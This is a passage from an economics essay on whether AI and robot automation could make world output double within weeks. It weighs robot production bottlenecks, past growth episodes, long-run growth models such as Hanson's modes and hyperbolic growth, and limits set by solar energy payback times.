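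Full automation also requires a great many robots, and manufacturers make very few that could do a person's job. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
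| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time across these types of robot is about three years. The established types are probably a better guide to long-run growth than humanoids, though robots that could do most manual work would attract far more investment than robot vacuum cleaners.

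Manufacturers could already get enough cameras, batteries and bearings for a much larger robot industry. The scarcest components are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. A typical humanoid uses 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six, so output can't exceed 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry gets any. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, another type, because 2 million are made each year and each robot needs four. More dexterous hands could increase the number of reducers per robot threefold or more.

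The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times 2025 output, or five doublings. At today's pace, makers of humanoid robots would reach it in two and a half years, which gives suppliers time to expand. If output doubled every month, they would reach it in five months, before anyone could finish a new reducer factory.

Suppliers should be able to expand a good deal, because making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

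They imagine such a surge starting at the end of 2027, when they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Most of 2028 would go into building factories. By the end of 2030, they consider annual output of 1.5–3 million clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, which would mean output doubling every six to twelve months. Based on wartime mobilisation alone, they would estimate 10–30 million, but they lower this because of the wait for factories and reducers.

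These numbers fit reasonably well with Binder's transition model, in which the stock of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if plants run day and night. The two estimates are based on very different evidence, so their agreement makes a build-up over several years more believable.

Denain and Rivière assume that people design and run the factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. Better management could speed up the first stage, since AI can direct human workers, as in the Forethought note, without robot bodies. Even part of the gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect would help a lot if it came in machine shops, reducer factories and construction. Robots could build later factories faster, but only after people had built the first ones.

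## How fast have economies and industries grown before?

No large economy has doubled its output in a year. The closest was probably France in 1946, when output rose by about half as the country recovered from war and occupation. A few very small economies have doubled in a year, and some industries have doubled in months. They did it by restarting idle capacity or by drawing workers, equipment and customers from a much larger economy. The world as a whole could restart idle capacity, but it has no larger economy to draw on.

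### The fastest national episodes

| Episode | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main source of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equatorial Guinea, 1997 | 150% | 9 months | New oil sold abroad |
| Libya, 2012 | 105% | 12 months | Recovery from civil war |
| France, 1946 | about 50% | 1.7 years | Recovery from world war |
| Guyana, 2020–2024 | 40% | 2.1 years | New oil sold abroad |
| United States, third quarter of 2020 | 35% | 2.3 years | Reopening after lockdown |
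| West Germany, 1948–1950 | 18% | 4.2 years | Idle factories, then investment and refugees |
| United States, 1941–1944 | 14.5% | 5.1 years | Idle workers, new workers and war plants |
| South Korea, 1966–1990 | 11% | 6.7 years | Added capital and labour |
| China, 1978–2018 | 9.5% | 7.6 years | Investment, foreign technology, workers leaving farms |
| Japan, 1950–1973 | 9.3% | 7.8 years | Investment and foreign technology |

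(Doubling times assume that growth continued at the same rate, which in the fastest cases it did not. The South Korean figure excludes farming.)

The wartime American rate comes from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPCA)*, which gives output of $1.68 trillion in 1941 and $2.52 trillion in 1944, in 2017 dollars. Guyana's comes from the yearly rates in FocusEconomics' *Guyana GDP*. The figures for France, West Germany and Japan follow the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates, and Equatorial Guinea's is from the World Bank. China's figures are official and probably overstate its growth somewhat.

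Faster episodes were generally shorter. Growth above 50% lasted about a year, growth of 15–20% lasted two or three years, and no large economy grew much faster than 10% for decades. Smaller countries have rarely done better for long. Werker (2012) lists countries that averaged more than 10% a year for at least eight years, and the causes include oil, recovery from collapse, economic liberalisation and money from abroad. Even 7% is hard to sustain. Between 1991 and 2015, 37 of the 41 least developed countries in UNCTAD's *Development and Globalization* (2016) grew that fast at least once, but only 13 did so for five or more years in a row.

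### Putting idle capacity back to work

Recoveries can be very fast because the factories, roads and skills already exist. Libya's output fell by roughly 60% during the civil war of 2011. It then grew 104.5% in 2012, according to the statistics page *Hot countries Compared by Economy > GDP > Real growth rate*. The economy was still about a fifth smaller than before the war.

The 2020 lockdowns produced a milder fall and rebound. American output rose 7.8% in the third quarter of that year, after a fall of 7.9%. That rise equals an annual rate of 34.9%, the highest in the quarterly series at DBnomics, which begins in 1947. In 2021 the five fastest-growing economies were Libya, the Maldives, Guyana, Macau and Aruba, according to GlobalData's *Real GDP Growth of Guyana*. The Maldives, Macau and Aruba depend on tourists, who had started travelling again.

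West Germany had the most striking recovery of any large industrial economy. In June 1948 the Western occupation authorities introduced a new currency, and the economic administrator Ludwig Erhard lifted many price controls. Industrial production rose by about half in six months, a pace that would double it in about ten months. Most of the factories had survived the bombing, but before the reform firms had little reason to sell goods for nearly worthless money. Some of the jump was probably output that firms had previously hidden from the authorities. Even after this jump, industry was producing less than 80% of what it had in 1936.

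The United States also entered the Second World War with a lot of unused labour. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and by 1944 it was about one in eighty. Most of the other new workers were women, who held 32% of civilian jobs in 1943, according to the BEA, the government's national accounts agency. Output grew 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, the three fastest years in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, which goes back to 1930. Growth then dropped to 7.9% in 1944, when hardly anyone was left to hire, and output fell 11.6% in 1946 as the government stopped buying weapons.

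Field (2018) argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that the mass production of ships and aircraft did little for the postwar economy, because nobody would want that mix of goods at those costs again. On this view, the war caused a one-time jump in output, much of it in goods that could not be used to produce anything else.

Turkmenistan's exceptional productivity growth in the early 2000s may also have come partly from restarting idle Soviet-era plants. Werker attributes the country's long boom to recovery from collapse, along with oil and natural gas.

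### What drove growth in East Asia?

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly for decades without a large stock of idle factories. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculates that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for the average resident of a non-Asian country. South Korean income per person therefore doubled nearly three times in thirty years.

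Many economists assumed that productivity in these countries had grown extraordinarily fast. Young (1994) tested this with growth accounting in *The Tyranny of Numbers*. He used census data to separate workers by age, sex and education, so that a better-educated workforce counted as more labour.

| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | From productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
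| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–1990 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–1990 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–1990 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

(Percentage points a year, at continuous rates. South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming.)

Added inputs account for about two-thirds of growth in Hong Kong, three-quarters in Taiwan, 85% in South Korea and all of it in Singapore. Productivity in these economies grew no faster than in some European and Latin American countries over equally long periods.

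The Singapore result is the most disputed. Young admits that the country's manufacturing statistics are poor, with at least 40% of the output in its production index not adjusted for inflation. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh later used wages and returns to capital instead of quantities, and estimated that Singapore's productivity growth was more than two percentage points a year higher than Young had found. For South Korea and Hong Kong, Hsieh's estimates were much the same as Young's, so the finding that added inputs were important there seems fairly secure.

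A country can add inputs on this scale only once. The share of Singapore's population with a job rose from 27% to 51%, so it could not double again. Investment rose from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984, which left little room for another large rise. South Korea's investment rose from about 5% of GDP in the early 1950s to nearly 40% by 1991.

Singapore also gives a rough idea of what machine labour might have changed. Capital grew 11.5% a year and effective labour only 5.7%, so each additional machine added less output than the one before. If effective labour had kept pace with capital, output would, by the same accounting, have grown 11.2% a year instead of 8.5%, and doubled in six years instead of eight. This estimate understates the benefit, because the extra output could have paid for more investment. But even an economy that invested 40% of its output and had as many workers as its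 machines could use would probably have needed several years to double.

### Catch-up growth and frontier growth

Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones by copying existing technology, which economists call catch-up growth. Japanese firms, for example, could license the transistor and oxygen steelmaking from abroad instead of inventing them. Countries at the technological frontier have to develop new methods themselves, and Davidson notes that their output per person has grown about 2% a year since 1900. World growth combines this frontier growth with catch-up growth and population growth.

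In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Tamay Besiroglu cites the East Asian booms as a reason not to dismiss growth of 20% a year. Matt Clancy accepts them as a reason to give fast growth some chance, but points out that a sudden influx of intelligence caused none of them. Both points seem right. The booms show that an economy can reorganise quickly enough to sustain growth of around 10% a year when someone else has already worked out what to build.

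If output per person everywhere caught up to the American level, world output would rise roughly three and a half times, or a little under two doublings. AI that could train workers and manage factories in poor countries might speed this up considerably. After that, any further growth from better technology would require new inventions.

### Oil states and their customers

Guyana, with about 814,000 people, has had the fastest sustained growth of any country in recent years. Oil companies began production off its coast at the end of 2019, and by 2024 the economy was 5.4 times as large as before. Growth slowed to just over 19% in 2025, according to Ignite News' *No clear overheating or competitiveness pressures in Guyana’s economy, IMF says* (2026). It rose to 33.3% in the first half of 2026, according to the country's president, quoted in Kaieteur News' *Pres. Ali touts 33.3% half-year growth*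 (2026).

Guyana's oil output grew 57.7% in 2024 and the rest of its economy 13.1%, according to the IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). These figures imply that oil contributed about nine-tenths of total growth. At 13.1% a year, non-oil output would still double in under six years, but its growth depended partly on oil revenue, which helped to pay for a huge programme of public construction.

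Guyana's growth also comes in steps, because each new oil field starts producing when a floating production ship arrives. Foreign shipyards build or convert these ships. The economy grew 20% in 2021 and 63% in 2022, when the second ship began work. Oil companies found the first field in 2015, more than four years before it produced oil.

Guyana could not have done this alone. It did not make the ships or drilling equipment, and it could not have used 225 million barrels of oil a year itself. According to the World Bank, it imported goods worth 93% of its GDP in 2019, the year before the boom, and exported goods worth 80% of GDP in 2024.

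### Why the world cannot repeat these episodes

A country can import machines faster than it could build them, and pay for them by exporting whatever it produces best. The world as a whole can't, because every machine that anyone buys has to be made somewhere. If all countries try to expand at once, they compete for the same machine tools, ships and turbines. For example, a worldwide shortage of gas turbines is complicating Guyana's plans for more electricity, according to *Guyana Credits Private Investment for Growth as Turbines Run Short* (Williams, 2026).

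Customers are just as hard to find. Guyana produces about 0.6% of the world's oil, so it was able to raise output by 58% in a year without much effect on the price. If every producer had done the same, buyers would have had no use for most of the extra oil. Balanced expansion avoids this problem because industries buy each other's output, but it can't be faster than the von Neumann growth rate. A country with access to world markets can exceed that rate while it remains small.

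The East Asian economies relied on the rest of the world in the same way. Singapore, for example, produced no cement before 1961 and built its early housing with imports. Japan and China were large enough to make much of their own equipment, and they grew more slowly than the oil states. But they also bought advanced machinery abroad and exported to richer countries.

Wartime America depended much less on foreign equipment, so it is a better guide to what a large economy can do with its own industries. From 1941 to 1944, when the government directed production and there was a great deal of spare labour, output grew at an average rate that would have doubled it in five years.

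### Industries that doubled in months

Single industries have grown much faster than any large economy.

| Industry | Period | Total growth | Average doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World solar power capacity | 2014–2024 | 10-fold | 3 years |
| American military aircraft built per year | 1940–1944 | 16-fold | 12 months |
| World AI computing capacity | since 2022 | 3.3-fold a year | 7 months |
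| American merchant ship tonnage delivered per year | 1941–1943 | 17-fold | 6 months |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold | 3.3 months |

The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. The doubling time lengthened from 7 months in the first year to 9 months in the second, 14 months in the third and more than six years in the last. These numbers understate the growth somewhat, because later aircraft included many more heavy bombers.

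Shipbuilding grew even faster at first. American yards delivered just over 1 million tons of merchant shipping in 1941, 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943. Most of this tonnage was Liberty ships, cargo vessels designed to be simple and assembled from large welded sections. The first took 244 days to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. One yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, as a publicity stunt using sections prepared in advance.

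The economist Peter Thompson found that increases in capital per worker explained about half of the gain that earlier researchers had credited to learning by doing in the Liberty programme. The yards were acquiring cranes and welding equipment as they gained experience. By 1944 deliveries had fallen to about 16 million tons, as the military needed fewer cargo ships and the yards turned to more complicated ones.

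Solar power is a more useful example for peacetime, since people bought it voluntarily and it has kept growing for decades. Capacity rose from less than 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 1,900 in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. It doubled roughly every two years over the whole period, but only every three years in the last decade.

Davidson wrote in 2021 that one objection to expecting explosive growth in the whole economy was that no part of it was growing explosively. AI has since weakened that objection. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, through both more chips and better ones.

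Revenue at Anthropic, a leading AI company, has grown even faster. It rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If computing capacity kept growing at Epoch AI's rate over that year, most of Anthropic's gain came from using a larger share of the world's chips or earning more from each one.

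That pace was already slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, so the doubling time rose from just over two months to more than five. The company also made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It had been renting chips faster than it could arrange cheaper ones.

Revenue is also a poor measure of output. It counts money that goes straight to suppliers, and one company's revenue can grow because customers leave another. But the AI industry as a whole has grown very fast, as Korinek and McKelvey's spending figures confirm.

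### How small sectors double so fast

A small industry can double by taking a tiny share of other industries' inputs. Suppose an industry uses 0.1% of an economy's workers and equipment, and must double both to double its output. The first doubling takes another 0.1% from other industries, which has little effect on them. By the ninth doubling, the industry needs an extra 25.6% of the whole economy's inputs. It then uses 51.2% of them, and a tenth doubling is impossible unless the economy grows. If the industry doubled every month, it would go from a thousandth of the economy to about half of it in nine months.

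The American aircraft industry went through much of this sequence. Its workforce grew from about 100,000 to 2 million, and the government stopped civilian car production in early 1942 to free factories and steel. Chrysler, for instance, converted a Detroit car plant to make anti-aircraft guns. By late 1943 workers were scarce across the country, and aircraft production nearly stopped growing.

AI is still early in the sequence. Anthropic's revenue rose at an annual rate of about $62 billion, roughly 0.05% of world output. If its revenue kept doubling every 3.3 months, it would equal today's world output in about three years. Long before then, Anthropic would need more chips and electricity than the rest of the economy could spare, and the industries that supply them would have to grow nearly as fast.

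### What if labour could be manufactured?

The historical record is therefore strong evidence against a doubling in weeks under ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence about full automation, because every economy in it depended on human workers. Besiroglu notes that biology limits population growth to a few percent a year, whereas the supply of computing grows with investment. An economy that could make its own workers would not face the shortage of workers that slowed Singapore's growth and eventually held back American aircraft production.

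The Gulf states have probably come closer than any other countries to having an unlimited workforce. Qatar's population grew almost entirely through migration from 744,000 in 2004 to 1.7 million in 2010, doubling in about five years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses Qatar to argue that abundant labour runs into diminishing returns, because the low pay and poor conditions of its guest workers reflect how little each additional worker is worth. This is not very convincing, since their pay also depends on what they could earn at home and on laws that tied them to one employer. A robot workforce would also differ from Qatar's because robots could build more robots.

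The same essay says growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented even for developing countries that are catching up. That seems true of large economies, though Guyana has exceeded 30% in most years since 2020 with the help of oil.

Some past episodes show how fast physical production can grow when labour is not the main constraint. In 1941 and 1942, American shipyards and aircraft factories could hire almost anyone they wanted and had first claim on materials. Aircraft production took seven to nine months to double. Ship deliveries doubled in about four months during 1942, but the government had started paying for new yards well before then, and the steel industry that supplied them was already enormous.

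If the whole economy doubled together, the steel industry would have to grow as fast as the shipyards, so overall growth should be slower than the best wartime industries achieved. AI managers and tireless robots could do better than the people who ran those industries, and they would have far better technology. But to double the economy every month, they would have to make every industry grow four times as fast as American shipping did in its best year.

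## Does the long record of accelerating growth point to doubling in weeks?

Growth has sped up far more over the very long run than in any modern boom. World output took roughly a quarter of a million years to double when people lived by foraging, but only 15 years in the 1950s and 1960s. This is a good reason to take the possibility of another acceleration seriously, but much weaker evidence for doubling in weeks, because that figure comes from only two earlier accelerations and very rough estimates for prehistory.

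### Fifteen doublings in twelve thousand years

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) compiled estimates of world output going back a million years. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so the early figures are mostly population estimates multiplied by a few hundred dollars a person. Estimated output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 prices, and has since doubled 15 times.

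| Doubling | Complete by about | Years it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 3850 BCE | 6,150 |
| 2nd | 2880 BCE | 970 |
| 3rd | 1860 BCE | 1,020 |
| 4th | 900 BCE | 960 |
| 5th | 420 BCE | 480 |
| 6th | 820 CE | 1,240 |
| 7th | 1420 | 600 |
| 8th | 1706 | 290 |
| 9th | 1832 | 126 |
| 10th | 1888 | 56 |
| 11th | 1921 | 33 |
| 12th | 1954 | 33 |
| 13th | 1969 | 15 |
| 14th | 1989 | 19 |
| 15th | 2010 | 21 |

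(Dates between Roodman's data points assume steady growth from one point to the next.)

The doubling time shows no clear trend from the second doubling to the seventh. It then falls steeply for five centuries and has risen a little since 1969. Researchers disagree about whether the record shows a series of separate jumps or one long, noisy acceleration.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argues that growth has sped up in separate jumps. In this account, the economy grows at a steady rate for a long time, until a new way of producing things becomes possible and grows so much faster that it takes over. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives rounded doubling times of 250,000 years for foraging, 1,000 for farming and 15 for industry. Farming sped growth up 250-fold, and industry sped it up another 67-fold. If the next jump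 were similar in size, output would double every three weeks to three months.

The original paper fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One version simply adds up four exponentials. Hanson's preferred version combines three with the CES formula:

Y = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a)

X and Z are the outputs of an old and a new mode, each growing at its own steady rate. A higher value of a makes the switch between them sharper. In the best fit, the switch from foraging to farming is sharp (a = 2.4) and the switch from farming to industry is very gradual (a = 0.094).

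| Mode | Rounded doubling time | Three modes, CES | Four modes, added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | – | – | 58 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern repeats | 3 weeks to 3 months | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 18 days to 4 years |

(The two fitted versions also use the speed-up from the growth of animal brains to the growth of foraging populations.)

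The two fitted versions match the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but they give very different forecasts. If the Industrial Revolution was a single large step, the next step should be large too, but if it was two smaller steps, the next mode might double output only every four years.

The shortest forecasts also depend on an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never achieved. In the CES version, growth was slower than that because the switch from farming was still under way. That version puts the halfway point of the switch in 2020, when its formula gives growth of about 5.7% a year. Actual growth averaged 3.6% in the 2010s and is now about 3%. The 6.3-year figure may explain part of the "week to a month" that Hanson gave in IEEE Spectrum, since the article's own numbers, a 15-year doubling time and speed-ups of 60 to 250, give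 three weeks to three months. Starting from today's doubling time of 23 years, speed-ups of 67 to 250 give doubling times of five weeks to four months.

Hanson tested the method on older data. Using only estimates up to 1900, the four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES version predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. This is encouraging for the four-mode version, but Hanson already knew how output had grown in the twentieth century when he chose the form of the model.

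The timing of the next jump is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted as many doublings as farming or foraging did, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996 under the CES version. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120.

### How much can two speed-ups tell us?

Suppose the ratios of 67 and 250 are random draws from a lognormal distribution, which is a generous assumption because nothing guarantees that such a distribution exists. The standard 80% prediction interval for a third draw then runs from about 4 to 4,300. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those ratios gives a new doubling time of between a little over a day and nearly four years. The range of three weeks to three months comes only from the two past ratios, and there is no good reason to expect the next ratio to fall between them.

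The growth of animal brains gives a third ratio of about 150, but Hanson acknowledges that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output.

The first ratio also depends on very little data. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson uses two population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman points out that the first comes from genetic evidence, which covers only the ancestors of people alive today, and they may have been a small part of the population at the time. The second seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the area and population density behind it imply nearly ten million people. Roodman instead uses older estimates, which are also mostly guesses. They still give a foraging doubling time of about 200,000 years, so the ratio changes little.

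### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

The rival account has no separate modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to an equation in which growth speeds up as the total rises. They projected, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population has since fallen far behind that projection, but the equation still fits much of the historical record surprisingly well. For output it is:

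growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Any B above zero makes each doubling quicker than the one before, a pattern usually called hyperbolic growth. The economist Michael Kremer estimated in 1993 that B was slightly above one for world population. Roodman's preferred estimate for output is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

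The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop between people and ideas. A larger population has more ideas, which raise output. For most of history, higher output mainly allowed more people to survive, and they had more ideas. Ideas can drive acceleration because any number of people can use the same one at once, whereas two farmers can't both plough with the same ox.

Roodman gives an example in an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which takes each input from 2 units to 6 and raises output ninefold, to 36. In the third generation output grows 49-fold.

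### Why the equation reaches infinity

When B is 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If the first takes 19 years, the second takes 13, the third 9, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 61 years, so output would be infinite by then. In general, the time until output becomes infinite is 1 ÷ (B × the current growth rate).

| Doubling time | Time left before infinity | Output compared with today |
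| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 32 years | 3.3 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 years | 220 times |
| 1 month | 3.2 months | 20,000 times |
| 1 week | 22 days | 290,000 times |

(B is 0.55, and growth starts at 3% a year.)

Even if this account is right, output would not start doubling every month until it was about 20,000 times as large as today. In Hanson's account, by contrast, once growth had noticeably left its usual range, output would be doubling every year within three years, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

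Roodman's own projection reaches infinity sooner, in a median year of 2047. His model includes random shocks, such as plagues and early inventions, yet the probability that output never reaches infinity is only about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the economy follows the fitted equation, but actual growth has already fallen behind it. At the 2019 level of output, the equation implies growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate.

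Infinite output is impossible, so at some point the equation must stop describing the economy. It unrealistically assumes that extra output raises growth immediately. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows that a similar model never reaches infinity if time advances in separate steps instead of continuously. Output can still become enormous, but delays such as the time it takes to build a factory would slow its rise. Limited resources could even reverse growth. When Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that production uses up, output soars and then collapses.

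Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, date the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, and interpret it as an abrupt change to a new regime. This seems about as much as anyone can conclude from the infinity itself, because the equation does not determine whether growth would stop accelerating at 10% a year or at monthly doubling. In Roodman's data, growth peaked at about 5% a year in the 1960s, and monthly doubling would need a continuous rate about 170 times as high.

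### Is the early record good enough?

Hyperbolic curves can fit past economic growth very closely. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that a hyperbolic curve explains 99.6% of the variation in world output from the year 1 to 1973. However, the large modern values dominate that statistic, and the data stop shortly after growth peaked.

A more impressive argument is that people could have made the projection long ago. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* suggests that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted infinite output around the early twenty-first century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds more variation. Projections from data for the years 0 to 500 give a date between 1700 and 2000, while those from data for 500 to 1000 give a date around 2100.

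These exercises assume that the ancient figures are real measurements. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) examines their sources and concludes that most are extremely unreliable. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE, for example, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Even taken at face value, the population data up to 1700 don't clearly show acceleration. Garfinkel's estimate of B for that period runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so steady exponential growth fits too.

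Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and they had no organised research. Growth may have risen when those constraints disappeared, without any earlier trend of acceleration. Some of the acceleration after 1500 may also have come from the lucky arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

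In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of the criticism of the data but thinks it leaves the overall question open. Growth clearly accelerated between 1500 and the twentieth century, when the data are best, and three steady modes fit that period badly. Christiano also argues that growth must have been slower in early farming times. If output grew fivefold from the year 0 to 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than any estimate allows.

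This last argument shows how fragile the evidence is. Christiano notes that if the estimate for the year 0 is half the true figure, growth from then to 1500 might have been only twofold. Steady growth at that rate would imply a 100-fold rise over the previous 10,000 years, which is within a factor of about two of the estimate in Roodman's data.

Roodman's checks partly address the worry about bad data. Multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moves the median date at which his model projects infinite output by only three or four years. But each check shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't test whether a few bad ones created the appearance of acceleration.

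Another of Roodman's tests supports Garfinkel. When Roodman fits the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Repeating the test for 1870 and 1913 gives similar results. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, so even the best-developed model of continuous acceleration needs something like a separate industrial transition.

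### Why has growth slowed since the 1960s?

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because people have had fewer children as they have become richer. In Roodman's data, output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s. Slower population growth directly accounts for a little over half of that fall, and may also have reduced the supply of new ideas. If extra output no longer leads to extra people, the feedback loop behind hyperbolic growth is missing one of its steps.

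Roodman is less convinced that the slowdown is permanent. Earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and half a century is short compared with the whole record. Population growth also does not fully explain steady growth. In the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed fairly stable.

Recent research on productivity gives little support to built-in acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that American total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, so its percentage growth gradually declines. But the pattern has changed before, as *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

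Machines could also restore the link between output and the size of the workforce. AI Impacts notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence could substitute for human labour. If it could, extra output could pay for more machine workers, much as it once supported more people.

### What can an extrapolation establish without a mechanism?

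The long record weakens a common argument against explosive growth, that growth in rich countries will probably remain steady because it has been steady for over a century. An equally confident forecast in 1700, based on thousands of years of slow growth, would have been badly wrong. On what Davidson calls the "ignorance perspective", if we don't understand why growth accelerated before, we should give some probability to its doing so again. Both accounts of history support that conclusion, as does a one-off industrial transition if another transition is possible.

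According to *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson's projection for the speed of the next acceleration is a reasonable best guess if growth modes follow a regular pattern, but there is no very strong reason to think they do. The abstract of Hanson's later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

Farming and industry sped up growth for reasons particular to them, such as stored food and cheap energy from coal, and those reasons do not determine how quickly one robot factory can build another. Hanson proposes that the next jump would come from factories making their own labour. We can estimate the speed of that process from the equipment, materials and building times it needs. With known production methods, the estimates come to several months or more, and two ratios from the distant past are not strong enough evidence to shorten them to weeks.

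## Could an energy system built for speed double in weeks?

Damon Binder has designed a solar power system that could, on paper, double about every 16 days if robots did all the work. It uses disposable plastic film in place of glass panels. But nobody has built it, and manufacturers do not yet mass-produce its most important component. With today's solar farms, even a fully automated economy could double only about every 17 months.

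The estimates of several months or more assume that factories keep using known production methods. Here Binder instead allows for decades of engineering progress within known physics.

### How payback time limits growth

A power source's energy payback time is how long it must run to deliver as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

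Suppose an economy has 1,000 of these panels and uses all their electricity to make more. On the first day they deliver 10,000 MJ, enough to make 100 new panels. The next day 1,100 panels deliver enough to make another 110, and after a week there are about 1,950. If each new panel started work immediately instead of the next morning, the number of panels would double every 6.9 days, which is 0.693 times the payback time.

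Other industries that run on these panels cannot grow faster than this for long without running short of power. They could delay the shortage by using less electricity per unit of output, but only up to a point. Payback time therefore limits how fast the whole economy can grow, even if energy is the only scarce input.

The true limit is lower, because an economy needs energy for more than making panels. To expand, an energy system must use a share of its output equal to its growth rate times its payback time. World solar capacity grew about 27% a year over the decade to 2024, a continuous rate of 0.24 per year. With a payback time of one year, that growth takes about a quarter of the panels' output. Doubling every year would take 69%, and doubling every month would take more than eight times their output, which is impossible.

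### Payback times today

Current solar systems take between six months and a little over a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. pv magazine's *IEA-PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment of PV Systems* (2024) gives about one year for a typical European rooftop. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, also give about a year, depending on location. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) finds 0.5 to 1.2 years for large American solar farms. A fact sheet from NREL, the American government laboratory behind the study, gives the low figure for Phoenix and the high figure for Seattle.

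Published payback times for other present-day energy sources are also around a year, according to Binder, although oil and gas extraction has a payback time of only 41 days in the American input-output tables.

Many of the solar payback times are too short for an economy that runs entirely on solar power. Researchers usually credit a panel with the fuel that power stations would have burned to generate the same electricity. Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) assumes that power stations turn 35% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so each unit of solar electricity counts as nearly three units of energy. This makes sense while solar power replaces coal and gas. But once electricity has to heat the furnaces that now burn fuel, each unit supplies only one unit of heat, and the payback time could be up to three times as long.

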